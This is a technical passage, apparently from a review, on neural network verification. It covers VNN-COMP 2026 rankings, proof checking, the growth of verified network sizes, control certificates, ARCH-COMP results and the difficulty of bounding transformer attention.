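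The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the hardware, however. SuperSimple, one of the three tools that ran only on CPUs, is basic by design, and SobolBox mainly searches for violations. PyRAT finished third in 2025 on a machine without a GPU and third again in 2026 on a machine with one. NNV also ran on a GPU machine, but it uses the GPU only for a method that gives probabilistic guarantees and runs everything else on the CPU.

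### vibecheck

The runner-up in 2026 was vibecheck, a newcomer. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that a person creates by telling an AI system what to write. Bak described the work in *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*, published in July 2026.

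According to its developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, MIP solving, adjustable slopes like those of α-CROWN, and star sets, which are another way of representing all the values a layer can produce. These techniques are established, but the developers call one component, a fast branch-and-bound solver for GPUs, "maybe new".

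vibecheck matched α,β-CROWN on 13 of the 24 benchmarks, beat it on two and fell behind on nine. The final gap was 65.4 points, and 38.9 of them came from a single benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly restricted to −1 and 1. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples there and vibecheck 22, and no tool proved anything. On proofs, then, the two were closer than the totals suggest.

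α,β-CROWN's team proposed seven of the benchmarks, but this gave the tool no advantage over vibecheck, which scored 646.1 on them in total to α,β-CROWN's 643.9. PyRAT, the next tool in the ranking, scored only 380.6.

Bak had developed nnenum years earlier and had helped to run the competition since its early editions, and α,β-CROWN's code was public. vibecheck is therefore good evidence that an expert with an AI assistant can quickly rebuild the state of the art, but weaker evidence that the assistant could have done so for someone who didn't already know which techniques to combine and how to test them. Stony Brook's other entry, nnenum, came eleventh, though it ran without a GPU and was entered in only about half the benchmarks.

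### SuperSimple

Kaulen entered SuperSimple, a basic tool that never splits a case, to see how many instances it could solve. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373, or 46%.

Nearly two thirds of these were counterexamples. SuperSimple found 1,007, about 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but it completed only 27% as many proofs. More than half of its solved instances came from safeNLP. On the other benchmarks, it solved 32% of the instances, while α,β-CROWN solved 91%. The leading verifiers therefore outperform a simple script in large part because they can finish difficult proofs.

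Kaulen also wanted to identify benchmarks that had become too easy. The clearest case is malbeware, a set of malware classifiers, where SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances and tied for second place. This benchmark leaves the top verifiers little room to improve. On TinyImageNet, by contrast, SuperSimple proved none of the 139 properties that α,β-CROWN proved.

### Tuning, filtering and changing benchmarks

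Teams may use different settings for each benchmark, so the competition's results reflect their skill in choosing settings. NNV's developers, for instance, select the method according to the size of the network and its input. A user with a new network has no such settings to start from and may get much worse results. NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool, unlike many others, runs on every benchmark without tuning, which makes its score a better guide to what an outsider could expect. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning in future competitions.

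Many proposers also filter their instances. For the ViT benchmark, which has two small vision transformers, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that an attack broke or that a simple CROWN-like method could prove robust. The 61.5% that α,β-CROWN solved is therefore its success rate on the remaining images, not the share of all images on which the networks are provably robust. The proposers of ml4acopf likewise adjusted the input regions and limits so that a simple attack would fail.

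Scores from different years aren't comparable either. The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks in 2025 to 24 in 2026. VGG16 and ReluSplitter counted only towards the extended track in 2025 but affected the main ranking in 2026. A tool's place also depends on which other tools enter. nnenum fell from sixth in 2025 to eleventh in 2026 because five tools that were not in the 2025 ranking finished above it. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

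### Trusting a claimed proof

The organisers check every counterexample, but they accept a claimed proof unless another tool refutes it. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances in 2026, 1,982 of them by claiming a proof. Rounding errors and programming bugs can make such a claim wrong without anyone noticing.

Under this scoring, a tool can gain points by guessing. If a property holds with probability p, answering "proved" earns 10·p − 150·(1 − p) points on average, assuming some other tool exposes every mistake. The average is positive when p is above 15/16, or about 94%. A wrong "proved" loses no points if nobody finds the counterexample.

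This has happened in practice with SobolBox. It samples the network's outputs, searches for extreme values and reports that the property holds if the values it found stay within the limit. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". They earned points on 204 instances, and the tool lost points for only two wrong answers in the whole regular track. On LinearizeNN, SobolBox got the full score of 100 without proving anything.

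On the ViT benchmark, ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported that all 200 properties hold. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them and scored 61.5, because scores were relative to ACT's result, which counted as 100. ACT's answers may all be correct, but the benchmark's proposers warn that it may fail to expose unsound verifiers because they removed the images with easily found counterexamples. Leaving out ACT's ViT results would not have changed the order of the final ranking.

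Benchmarks with known answers can reveal an unreliable verifier, but passing them doesn't confirm its verdict on any other network. SAT ReLU's answers are known by construction, and SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on SoundnessBench, and α,β-CROWN, whose team designed SoundnessBench, gave one. The organisers plan to explore using known answers as the ground truth.

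A better solution is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. For the claim y ≤ 2.5 in the two-neuron example, the proof could list the three cases that branch and bound discarded, with the inequalities that bound y in each. The checker must confirm that the cases cover every on/off pattern and that each inequality follows from the network's weights. It doesn't need to search for good splits or slopes, which takes most of the verifier's computation and its most complicated code. Because the checker does less work, it can also use exact arithmetic. However, the proofs can be large. On the Base classifier, β-CROWN with its better splitting rule examined an average of 208,018 cases per property, so a complete proof could need about 100,000 entries.

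Isac, Barrett and colleagues introduced proof production for verifiers based on constraint solving in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Marabou's certificates come from this line of work. NeuralSAT's developers address both producing proofs and checking them in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*.

The checker is also a program and could contain mistakes, so Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a separate checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. They say it gives stronger independent guarantees than before. It could also let mathematicians and engineers call network verifiers from proof assistants, many of which already call SMT solvers.

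## The network sizes proved, from 2017 to 2026

Parameter count is the simplest measure of how verification has scaled. In 2017, Reluplex proved properties of networks with about 13,000 parameters each. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved properties of VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many. This comparison doesn't account for what the properties were, how many of them the verifiers could prove, or what machines they used.

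### From 13,000 parameters to 138 million

The examples in this table show how network size grew. The last column counts only proofs, because a successful attack may be enough to find a counterexample in a large network.

| Year | Network | ReLUs | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ACAS Xu | 300 | 13,000 | 5 | Ten requirements on the advice | 130 of 171 instances |
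| 2019 | CIFAR-10 residual network | 107,496 | – | 3,072 | Robustness, ε = 8/255 | 22.4% of test images |
| 2022 | Largest CIFAR-100 ResNet | 68,836 | 31.6 million (doubtful) | 3,072 | Robustness, ε = 1/255 | 27.5% of test images |
| 2026 | VGG16 | 13.6 million | 138 million | 150,528 | Robustness to changes in one or more pixels | 18 of 18 instances |

The first row adds up the results of Katz and colleagues, who also refuted 36 instances. The second row comes from the published version of Tjeng and colleagues' MIPVerify paper. The network in that row misclassified most of the unaltered test images.

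The 2022 row comes from *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022). The row describes the largest of four residual networks (ResNets), in which some connections skip layers. The four networks classify small colour photographs into 100 classes, and plain CROWN was enough for the proofs.

The parameter count in that row is probably too high. For the three ResNets that also appear in the 2026 competition, the 2022 figures are almost exactly four times those Ladner and colleagues give (for example, 15.2 million versus 3.8 million). A parameter usually takes four bytes, so the older figures may be file sizes in megabytes. If so, the largest ResNet had about 7.9 million parameters.

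The ranking also depends on how one measures size. The 2019 network has more ReLUs than the 2022 one, even though the 2022 network comes from a benchmark designed to test scalability.

The largest network size has not increased since 2022. Stanley Bak proposed VGG16 for that year's competition to scale up the networks that verifiers analyse, and it is still the largest network in the overview of the 2026 benchmarks. The CIFAR-100 benchmark has shrunk from four ResNets to two.

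### ACAS Xu as a fixed yardstick

The ACAS Xu networks have not changed since 2017, so they are a fairer measure of progress than a list of ever larger networks. According to Müller and colleagues, the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. The competition tests properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. A limit of 116 seconds per instance keeps the total time just under six hours.

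Verifiers have needed less and less time for this set. In 2017, BaBSB failed to solve a few properties within an hour each, and by 2023 nnenum had solved the full set with a limit of 15 minutes per property. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT solved the full set within 116 seconds per instance, proving 139 instances and finding counterexamples for the other 47. CORA, NeuralSAT, Bright and NNV each solved at least 95% without a wrong answer. SuperSimple, which never splits a case, solved only 92 of the 186 instances, so simple bounds and attacks still leave about half undecided.

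Ladner and colleagues also publish each tool's time on each instance. The first 45 ACAS Xu entries are all proofs, and they appear to be property 1 on each of the 45 networks. Property 1 took Reluplex the most time in total.

| | Reluplex, 2017 | nnenum, 2026 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks proved | 41 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Total time | 110 hours | 8 minutes | 73 seconds |
| Mean per network | 2.7 hours | 11 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
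| Machine | One case at a time, no GPU | 64 virtual processors, no GPU | 32 virtual processors and a GPU |

The 2026 times exclude startup, which takes about 7.5 seconds per instance for PyRAT and about 0.9 seconds for nnenum. With startup included, the two tools' times would be much closer, but both tools would still be hundreds of times faster than Reluplex.

Three tools had perfect scores on the original benchmark, so it no longer separates the best tools. The 2026 extended track added two new sets of properties for ACAS Xu networks, called isomorphic ACAS Xu and monotonic ACAS Xu. On the isomorphic set, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, 46 of them with proofs, while PyRAT solved 40 and vibecheck 38. On the monotonic set, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties, so none of the properties could be proved.

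### How much of the gain comes from hardware

Faster machines explain only part of the improvement on ACAS Xu. nnenum is the more useful comparison with Reluplex because neither used a GPU. On property 1, nnenum was about 900 times as fast. Reluplex examined its cases one at a time, while nnenum had 64 virtual processors, so parallel processing could account for a factor of 64 at most. Better algorithms and faster individual processors account for the remaining factor of about 14, and probably more, since few programs use 64 processors perfectly.

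Software alone also made Marabou 2.0 much faster than its early version, since both ran on a single processor core.

The competition's hardware has hardly changed since 2022. Müller and colleagues list five types of machine, including the three that teams could still choose in 2026, and price those three at around three dollars an hour each. Brix and colleagues list the same three for 2024, as do Kaulen and colleagues for 2025. α,β-CROWN ran on the machine with the A10G GPU every year from 2024 to 2026, so any progress it made in those years came from its software.

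That progress is hard to see on the CIFAR-100 benchmark. Zhou and colleagues reported 125 proofs with BICCOS on the 2024 version. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, which includes BICCOS, proved 127. The two runs used different machines, so the two extra proofs are weak evidence of improvement.

GPUs seem to matter more for large networks. All four tools that proved anything about VGG16 ran on the A10G GPU machine, while nnenum and SuperSimple, which used only CPUs, proved nothing about it. But ACT and n2v also ran on that machine and solved no VGG16 instances, so a GPU alone isn't enough.

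At 2022 prices, running one tool on the whole VGG16 benchmark for the full six hours costs about 18 dollars.

### The VGG16 properties

VGG16 sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. It takes 150,528 inputs, three colour values for each pixel in a 224 by 224 image. To create the properties, Bak took images from different categories and randomly chose which pixels to change. Each property requires the classification to stay the same while those pixels vary within set limits.

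In the 2022 version, the number of varying inputs per property ranged from one to more than 95,000. Müller and colleagues explain that Bak left out properties in which every input varies because they caused a problem for the program that reads the property files. In the 2026 description, the range extends to all 150,528 inputs.

The results for 2026 were:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
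| α,β-CROWN | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| vibecheck | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| PyRAT | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 15 | 0 | 3 |

Three tools other than α,β-CROWN therefore proved at least 15 of the 18 properties. This makes it less likely that most of the proofs result from an error unique to one program, although the organisers did not check any of them independently.

In 2022, Bak reported that nnenum could now analyse VGG16 because it could convert each max-pooling layer into several ReLU layers. VGG16 was also among nnenum's benchmarks in 2024 and 2025. But in 2026 nnenum solved none of the 18 VGG16 instances, so being able to analyse a network does not guarantee a proof within the time limit.

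The competition's descriptions give the number of varying inputs but not ε, the amount by which each may change. This is a serious gap because a property that covers all 150,528 inputs can still be easy to verify if ε is small enough. Attacks usually succeed against ordinary ImageNet classifiers when every colour value can change by as little as 1/255. Since all 18 properties hold, the ones with the most varying inputs probably allow much smaller changes than that.

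### Smaller networks with fewer proofs

If parameter count determined difficulty, α,β-CROWN's perfect score on VGG16 would imply perfect scores on everything smaller. The 2026 results show no such pattern.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
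| TLLVerifyBench (lattice networks) | 0.02–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| NN4Sys (databases and video streaming) | 0.03–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |

All the results are for α,β-CROWN. On TinyImageNet, vibecheck did slightly better, with the same number of proofs and one more counterexample.

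The CIFAR-100 ResNets have less than 3% as many parameters as VGG16, but α,β-CROWN proved only 63.5% of their properties, found counterexamples to others, and left a fifth of the instances undecided. The other tools proved fewer, from vibecheck's 125 down to none for SuperSimple and n2v. NNV reported 93 proofs, some of which may rely on its probabilistic method.

These percentages leave out the images that plain CROWN could prove robust. Müller and colleagues give results for whole test sets at the same ε of 1/255, which can be used to estimate the total number of images the verifier could prove robust.

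On the medium CIFAR-100 network, an attack failed on 40.42% of the test images and CROWN proved 29.08% robust, leaving 11.34% undecided. Most of the competition's instances come from these undecided images. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the 167 instances it didn't refute, or 76%. If it did equally well on all the undecided images, it would prove another 8.6% of the test images robust, for a total of about 38%.

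| Network | Correct on unaltered images | Withstood an attack | Proved by CROWN | Estimated total for α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, medium | 54.57% | 40.42% | 29.08% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100, large | 53.24% | 39.31% | 29.89% | 37% |
| TinyImageNet | 35.04% | 21.85% | 13.51% | 21% |

The last column is only a rough estimate. It suggests that, for the CIFAR-100 networks, α,β-CROWN would leave only about 2 to 3% of all test images undecided. The larger problem is that the networks misclassify nearly half the unaltered images and attacks succeed on about another 14%, so no verifier can prove those images robust.

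The designers of these networks also trained them with verification in mind. For the medium CIFAR-100 network, they put 95% of the weight on a loss based on CROWN-IBP and 5% on a loss on attacked images. For the larger CIFAR-100 network and the TinyImageNet network, they used 99% and 1%. They report that training on attacked images alone produced networks that nobody could verify, while training with CROWN-IBP alone produced networks that had low accuracy and were too easy to verify for a competition.

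### The traffic-sign networks

No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, although the largest has only 1.8 million parameters. But at most nine proofs were possible, because α,β-CROWN showed that 36 of the 45 properties are false.

Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara trained the three networks to recognise 43 kinds of German road sign. The networks classify between 81.54% and 96.45% of German test images correctly. For each network, the researchers picked three images at random and set ε to 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably on the usual 0-to-255 colour scale. Each instance had a time limit of 480 seconds. The largest ε is nearly twice the 8/255 that is already difficult for colour-image classifiers trained to be robust, which helps explain the number of counterexamples.

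These are binarised networks, in which nearly all weights are −1 or 1. They save memory and energy, which makes them attractive for cars. But they replace the ReLU with the sign function, which outputs −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so they are awkward for methods that rely on straight lines or gradients.

The triangle relaxation of a ReLU shrinks as the range of its input z narrows. If z lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the triangle rises at most 0.05 above the ReLU. The sign function still jumps from −1 to 1 in that range, so its relaxation has to allow a difference of 2, however narrow the range becomes, unless the verifier can show that z never changes sign.

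The sign function also makes attacks harder. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so an attack that follows the slope gets no information about which way to move the input. This is probably part of why the number of counterexamples found ranged from 36 for α,β-CROWN down to one for PyRAT.

### What "138 million parameters verified" leaves out

In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved that the classification given by VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters, stays the same within 18 chosen regions, each around one image. The proofs don't apply to any other photograph, so they don't guarantee the behavior of the network as a whole. Unlike the CIFAR-100 figures, they also don't give the share of test images for which the network is robust, because the number of input values allowed to change differs between properties.

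Even in those regions, much of VGG16 may add little to the verification problem. When only one input varies, the network's output is a function of a single number, which one could in principle graph. In the two-neuron example with x2 fixed at 0.2, only three of the four on/off patterns occur as x1 goes from −1 to 1: y is 0 until x1 reaches −0.2, then rises with slope 1 until 0.2 and with slope 2 after that.

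In VGG16, each first-layer neuron reads a 3×3 patch of pixels, and the layer applies 64 filters at every position. Changing one pixel can therefore affect at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The others receive the same inputs as before, so no calculation is needed to show that they are stable. The affected area widens from layer to layer, but the verifier starts with a far smaller problem than the size of the network suggests. If all pixels vary, every neuron in the first layer may change.

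The parameter count is also a poor measure of how many neurons a verifier might have to split. In the standard VGG16 design, the three fully connected layers at the end hold about 124 million of the 138 million parameters but only 8,192 of the 13.6 million ReLUs. The convolutional layers contain almost all the ReLUs but need few parameters because they apply the same weights at every position in the image.

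The lattice networks in TLLVerifyBench have up to 67 million parameters, but Ladner and colleagues explain that many of these weights are zero. The original networks have several parallel paths. The proposer rewrote them as ordinary fully connected networks so that more tools could read them, and the missing connections became zeros. The networks also have only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input region directly. Four sound tools solved all 32 instances.

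## What the proved properties say about behaviour

Each of the 18 proofs about VGG16 covers a region around one photograph. Verifiers have also proved claims about every state of a small control system. An engineer can learn far more about what the system will do from such a claim, even though its network has a few thousand parameters and VGG16 has 138 million.

### Local robustness

A local robustness proof shows that a network's classification stays the same near one input, but not that the classification is right. If a network labels a photograph of a lorry as a ship, a verifier can still prove that label robust. Verified accuracy therefore counts only correctly classified images, so it depends on how people labelled the photographs.

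The proof also doesn't cover changes that look small to a person but alter some pixels a lot. Moving a camera sideways, for example, can turn a pixel at the edge of an object from black to white. VNN-COMP's MetaRoom benchmark covers camera movement by using a dense three-dimensional scan of a room to work out the lowest and highest value of each pixel as the camera moves within a small range. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 instances and refuted six. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, and a camera on a moving robot would shake far more.

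### Requirements on whole regions

The ACAS Xu requirements are broader. Each states which advice is acceptable throughout a kind of situation, such as a nearby intruder approaching from the left. They don't require labelled examples.

Collins Aerospace proposed a benchmark that includes both kinds of property. Its three networks use sensor readings to estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Some properties concern small regions around a recorded example, and either let 2 to 16 inputs change by 5 to 40% or require the estimate to move in the expected direction as the readings shift. Others are "if-then" rules, which require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in given ranges. Seven tools settled all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17.

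A few tasks can be specified completely. One is the learned index, a network that predicts where a record sits in a sorted database. Its specification can be complete only because it replaces a table that an ordinary program can search for the right position of every key. The NN4Sys benchmark can therefore pair intervals of keys with the intervals of positions that the network must return. Proving such properties for every key would show that the index works to within a stated error.

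### Relations between runs and between networks

Some requirements compare two runs of a network, or two different networks. The first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's property language, allowed only one network with one input and one output. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that researchers worked around this by merging several networks into one file before verification. They object that a verifier then cannot share bounds between copies of the same network, and that the merged file is not the one people deploy.

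In version 2.0, a property file can declare several networks and state how they are related. "Equal-to" means the same network runs twice, which is needed to state a monotonicity claim. "Isomorphic-to" means two networks have the same structure but may have different weights. This suits claims that retraining or quantisation (storing the weights with less precision) has not changed a network's behaviour.

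The two-neuron example can illustrate both. If two runs have the same x2 but the second has a larger x1, y is never lower in the second run, because raising x1 raises both z1 and z2. Bounding the runs separately can't prove this, since y can be anywhere from 0 to 2 in each. The verifier has to carry the relation between the inputs through both copies of the network. The same claim about x2 is false. With x1 at 0, raising x2 from −1 to 0 lowers y from 1 to 0, so this pair of inputs is a counterexample.

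Suppose a second network stores the weight of x1 in z1 as 0.9 instead of 1. Its z1 differs from the original by at most 0.1, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the two outputs differ by at most 0.1 on any shared input. Bounding each network's output separately would allow a difference of 2.

VNN-COMP 2026 applied these ideas to variants of ACAS Xu. Ladner and colleagues have not yet published descriptions of the two benchmarks, so this paragraph assumes that their names match the terms in VNN-LIB 2.0. On the "isomorphic" set, α,β-CROWN proved 46 of the 50 claims comparing two networks. Retraining a network normally invalidates earlier proofs about it, but a proof comparing the old and new networks can extend those results. If a verifier has shown that the old network's output never exceeds 2 and that the new one differs by at most 0.1, the new output never exceeds 2.1. The new network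 may still have inherited the old one's mistakes, since the comparison does not show whether either is right.

All 50 monotonicity claims were false. This is unsurprising, because nobody trained the networks to be monotonic, and the claims themselves may be at fault, as property 2 was in 2017. Verifiers can prove monotonicity for other networks. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in the NN4Sys benchmark, which include monotonicity claims about networks that estimate the size of a database query's result or choose the quality of a video stream.

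### Safety certificates and Lyapunov functions

A controller acts repeatedly, so engineers want guarantees about long sequences of actions. A verifier can provide such a guarantee by checking a single step, if it has a suitable function of the system's state.

Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane and must stay within 1.5 metres of it. The controller halves the distance at every step, so the next state is x⁺ = 0.5·x. A safety certificate is a function B that is zero or negative only in acceptable states. Here B(x) = |x| − 1 will do, since it is zero or negative only within 1 metre of the centre. The verifier must then prove that the car cannot leave this set:

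B(x⁺) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0.

This holds because halving a distance of at most 1 metre leaves at most 0.5 metres. A car that starts in the set therefore stays in it at every later step.

A Lyapunov function V, which serves to prove that a system settles into a desired state, is zero in that state and positive elsewhere. It must also fall at every step:

V(x⁺) < V(x) for every x other than 0.

V(x) = |x| meets this condition, and two neurons can compute it, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For harder systems, researchers train networks to serve as B or V. They combine the trained network with the controller and a model of the physics, and the verifier treats the result as one network.

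The cersyve benchmark contains joined networks of this kind for safety certificates, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables. Each property covers an entire bounded state space. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and NeuralSAT each proved six of the 12 instances and refuted the other six. Each task comes with a pre-trained certificate and a fine-tuned one, so the even split may reflect the benefit of fine-tuning.

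LSNC-ReLU concerns a Lyapunov function, V, for a drone that moves in two dimensions. Its six-input network is the 275-parameter one on which only α,β-CROWN and vibecheck proved anything. Each property covers a randomly chosen ring of states where V lies between two values. Both tools proved 68 of the 80 properties, which establishes stability only for the rings those 68 cover. Both refuted the other 12, and because all 80 instances use the same network, these counterexamples show that the required conditions fail in some states.

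### Networks steering simulated systems

Without a certificate, a tool can follow the system forward in time. It starts with a set of possible states, bounds the controller's outputs, uses the equations of motion to bound the next states, and repeats. The bounds contain every possible path, but they tend to loosen at each step, much as interval bounds do from layer to layer in a deep network.

A separate yearly competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for this problem. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) performed on 12 simulated systems. The table shows some of the results.

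| System | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car in front slows suddenly | All four tools proved it, in 3.2 s or less |
| Drone with 12 state variables | Settle at the target altitude within 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Robot, ordinary training | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in 6 s | CORA proved it in 412 s |
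| Robot, robust training | The same | CORA proved it in 2.3 s |
| Aeroplane | Stay within limits on position and angle for 2 s | Three tools refuted it |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Stay almost upright and centred from 8 to 10 s | CORA proved it for a smaller set of starting states |
| Spacecraft docking | Stay under a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 s | No tool settled it |

The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and their size is not the main obstacle to verification. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking problem to its nonlinear speed limit, and the difficulty of the pole problem to the controller's frequent updates. Robust training made the robot about 180 times faster to verify with CORA, a much larger gain than most software improvements have brought. The list of settled problems has hardly changed since 2025.

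### How a proof depends on its model

The stability proof in the lane example is correct, but it assumes that the car moves exactly as the controller commands. If a steady crosswind pushes the car 0.2 metres sideways at every step, the update becomes x⁺ = 0.5·x + 0.2. A car 0.3 metres from the centre then moves to 0.35 metres, which violates the Lyapunov condition, and the car eventually settles 0.4 metres off centre. The safety certificate still holds, because a car within 1 metre of the centre is at most 0.7 metres away after the next step.

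Two of the ARCH-COMP problems show the same dependence. In one, a network advises a pilot whose aircraft is about 130 feet above another and descending towards it. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. For an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the property assuming the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. They refuted it for a pilot who always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

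The other problem is a pendulum. Three tools proved that its controller works when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds, while immrax, which assumes continuous updates, found a violation. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) had reported a disagreement on the same problem a year earlier. In LSNC-ReLU, the model of the drone's motion is a small trained network, and the proofs do not cover that network's errors.

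Most verifiers assume that a network computes with exact real numbers, although computers round. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets users explicitly permit this assumption when they write a property, which at least makes it visible. The assumption can affect a verdict when the margin is very small. On a new cruise control benchmark with 50 properties in VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and PyRAT refuted 17, so at least one property counted as both proved and refuted. The competition's tolerance of 0.0001 allows this when a supposed counterexample's output falls just short of a real violation.

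Engineers can reduce the dependence by proving a property for a range of models. The lane certificate holds for any crosswind that moves the car by up to 0.5 metres per step, and one of the ARCH-COMP problems includes a small bounded disturbance of this kind. Someone still has to establish that the wind never exceeds the limit, but measurements can help with that. A wider range also makes the proof harder, because the set of possible states grows faster.

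### Requirements that nobody can write down

A control requirement can be written as a formula over distances, speeds and angles, but a perception requirement, such as Albarghouthi's example of recognising a cat, usually can't. Verifying that a network detects pedestrians would require a condition on pixel values that is true exactly when a photograph contains a pedestrian, and that condition could replace the network. "Harmless" is even harder to specify, because whether an output does harm depends on who receives it and what they do next, which the network's outputs don't include.

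Suppose an engineer proves that a car always stops before it reaches any pedestrian its camera network has detected. The proof does not cover pedestrians the network misses, and a faster verifier would not change that, though a missed pedestrian may be the more likely cause of an accident. Robustness proofs avoid this problem by starting from a photograph that a person has labelled, and comparisons between networks avoid it by treating one network as the reference.

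### Generative networks as specifications

One partial solution is to replace the missing formula with a second, generative network. This network turns a few numbers into an image, so a region of those numbers can represent a family of realistic images.

The cGAN benchmark applies this approach to pictures of a vehicle on the road ahead. A generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of the scene. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the distance from the picture. The property requires this estimate to match the distance given to the generator within a small margin. α,β-CROWN proved eight of the 21 instances, refuted 12 and left one undecided.

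These proofs establish only that two networks agree. If the generator drew vehicles too close and the discriminator made the opposite error, the property could hold even though both were wrong. If there is a counterexample, either network may be wrong. The proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce from five numbers, whereas even a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has at least 1,024 values. A real photograph will almost never match one of the generated pictures exactly, so it falls outside the proofs.

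The distribution-shift benchmark, proposed by the Marabou team, is more convincing. Its generator produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and a separate classifier must still recognise the digit. The correct answer comes from the original image, so matching errors in the two networks can't satisfy the property. Six tools settled all 72 instances, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. But slanting is a simple geometric operation, so one could check the generator against a formula. No such check exists for a generator of pedestrians. Researchers can test it on samples but can't prove that it covers every way a pedestrian might look.

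The same limitation applies to control. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a generator instead of a camera. The generator produces each image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers describing the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 instances. Eight of the nine were sound, and they proved that the steering stays close to a simple linear rule in 59 instances. A tool for analysing control loops could then use the linear rule in place of the network. The resulting proof that the aircraft stays on the taxiway would depend on both the generated images and the model of the aircraft's motion.

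## How far the tools are from large language models

Large language models generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. No formula defines "harmless", but one can state narrower claims precisely, such as that the predicted token stays the same when the numbers representing a prompt change slightly. Verifiers struggle even with these narrower claims. Almost all large language models are transformers, whose central operation, attention, is harder to bound than a layer of ReLUs.

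### Why attention is harder to bound

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, and uses attention to pass information between positions in the text. For each position, it first computes three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. Attention then takes three steps:

1. Multiply the position's query by the key of every position, number by number, and add up the products. This gives one score per position.
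2. Apply the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. Multiply each position's value by its weight and add up the results.

In a ReLU network, every multiplication is by a fixed weight, so it is linear in the input. Steps 1 and 3 of attention instead multiply two values that both depend on the input.

To see the effect, suppose a network multiplied z1 and z2 from the two-neuron example instead of applying ReLUs to them. Both lie between −2 and 2, so z1 + 2 and 2 − z2 are never negative, and neither is their product. Expanding that product gives

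z1·z2 ≤ 2·z1 − 2·z2 + 4 = 4 + 4·x2.

Swapping z1 and z2 gives a second bound, 4 − 4·x2. Each bound alone allows values up to 8, and their average is 4. The true product, x1² − x2², never exceeds 1, and splitting narrows this gap only slowly.

| Split | Best linear upper bound on z1·z2 |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| On the sign of z1 | 2.67 |
| On the signs of z1 and z2 | 2 |

As with other curved functions, no number of splits makes the bounds on a product exact, so GenBaB may need many cases. Attention also contains many products. For a text of 1,000 tokens and queries of 64 numbers, step 1 alone can involve 64 million products.

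The softmax in step 2 replaces each score with its exponential and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. If there are two positions and both scores lie between −1 and 1, the first weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately gives a range of 0.07 to 3.7, although no weight can exceed 1. Even exact bounds on each weight lose information, because they ignore the constraint that the weights add up to 1. If both positions have a value of 1, the output is exactly 1, but treating the weights as independent gives a range of 0.24 to 1.76.

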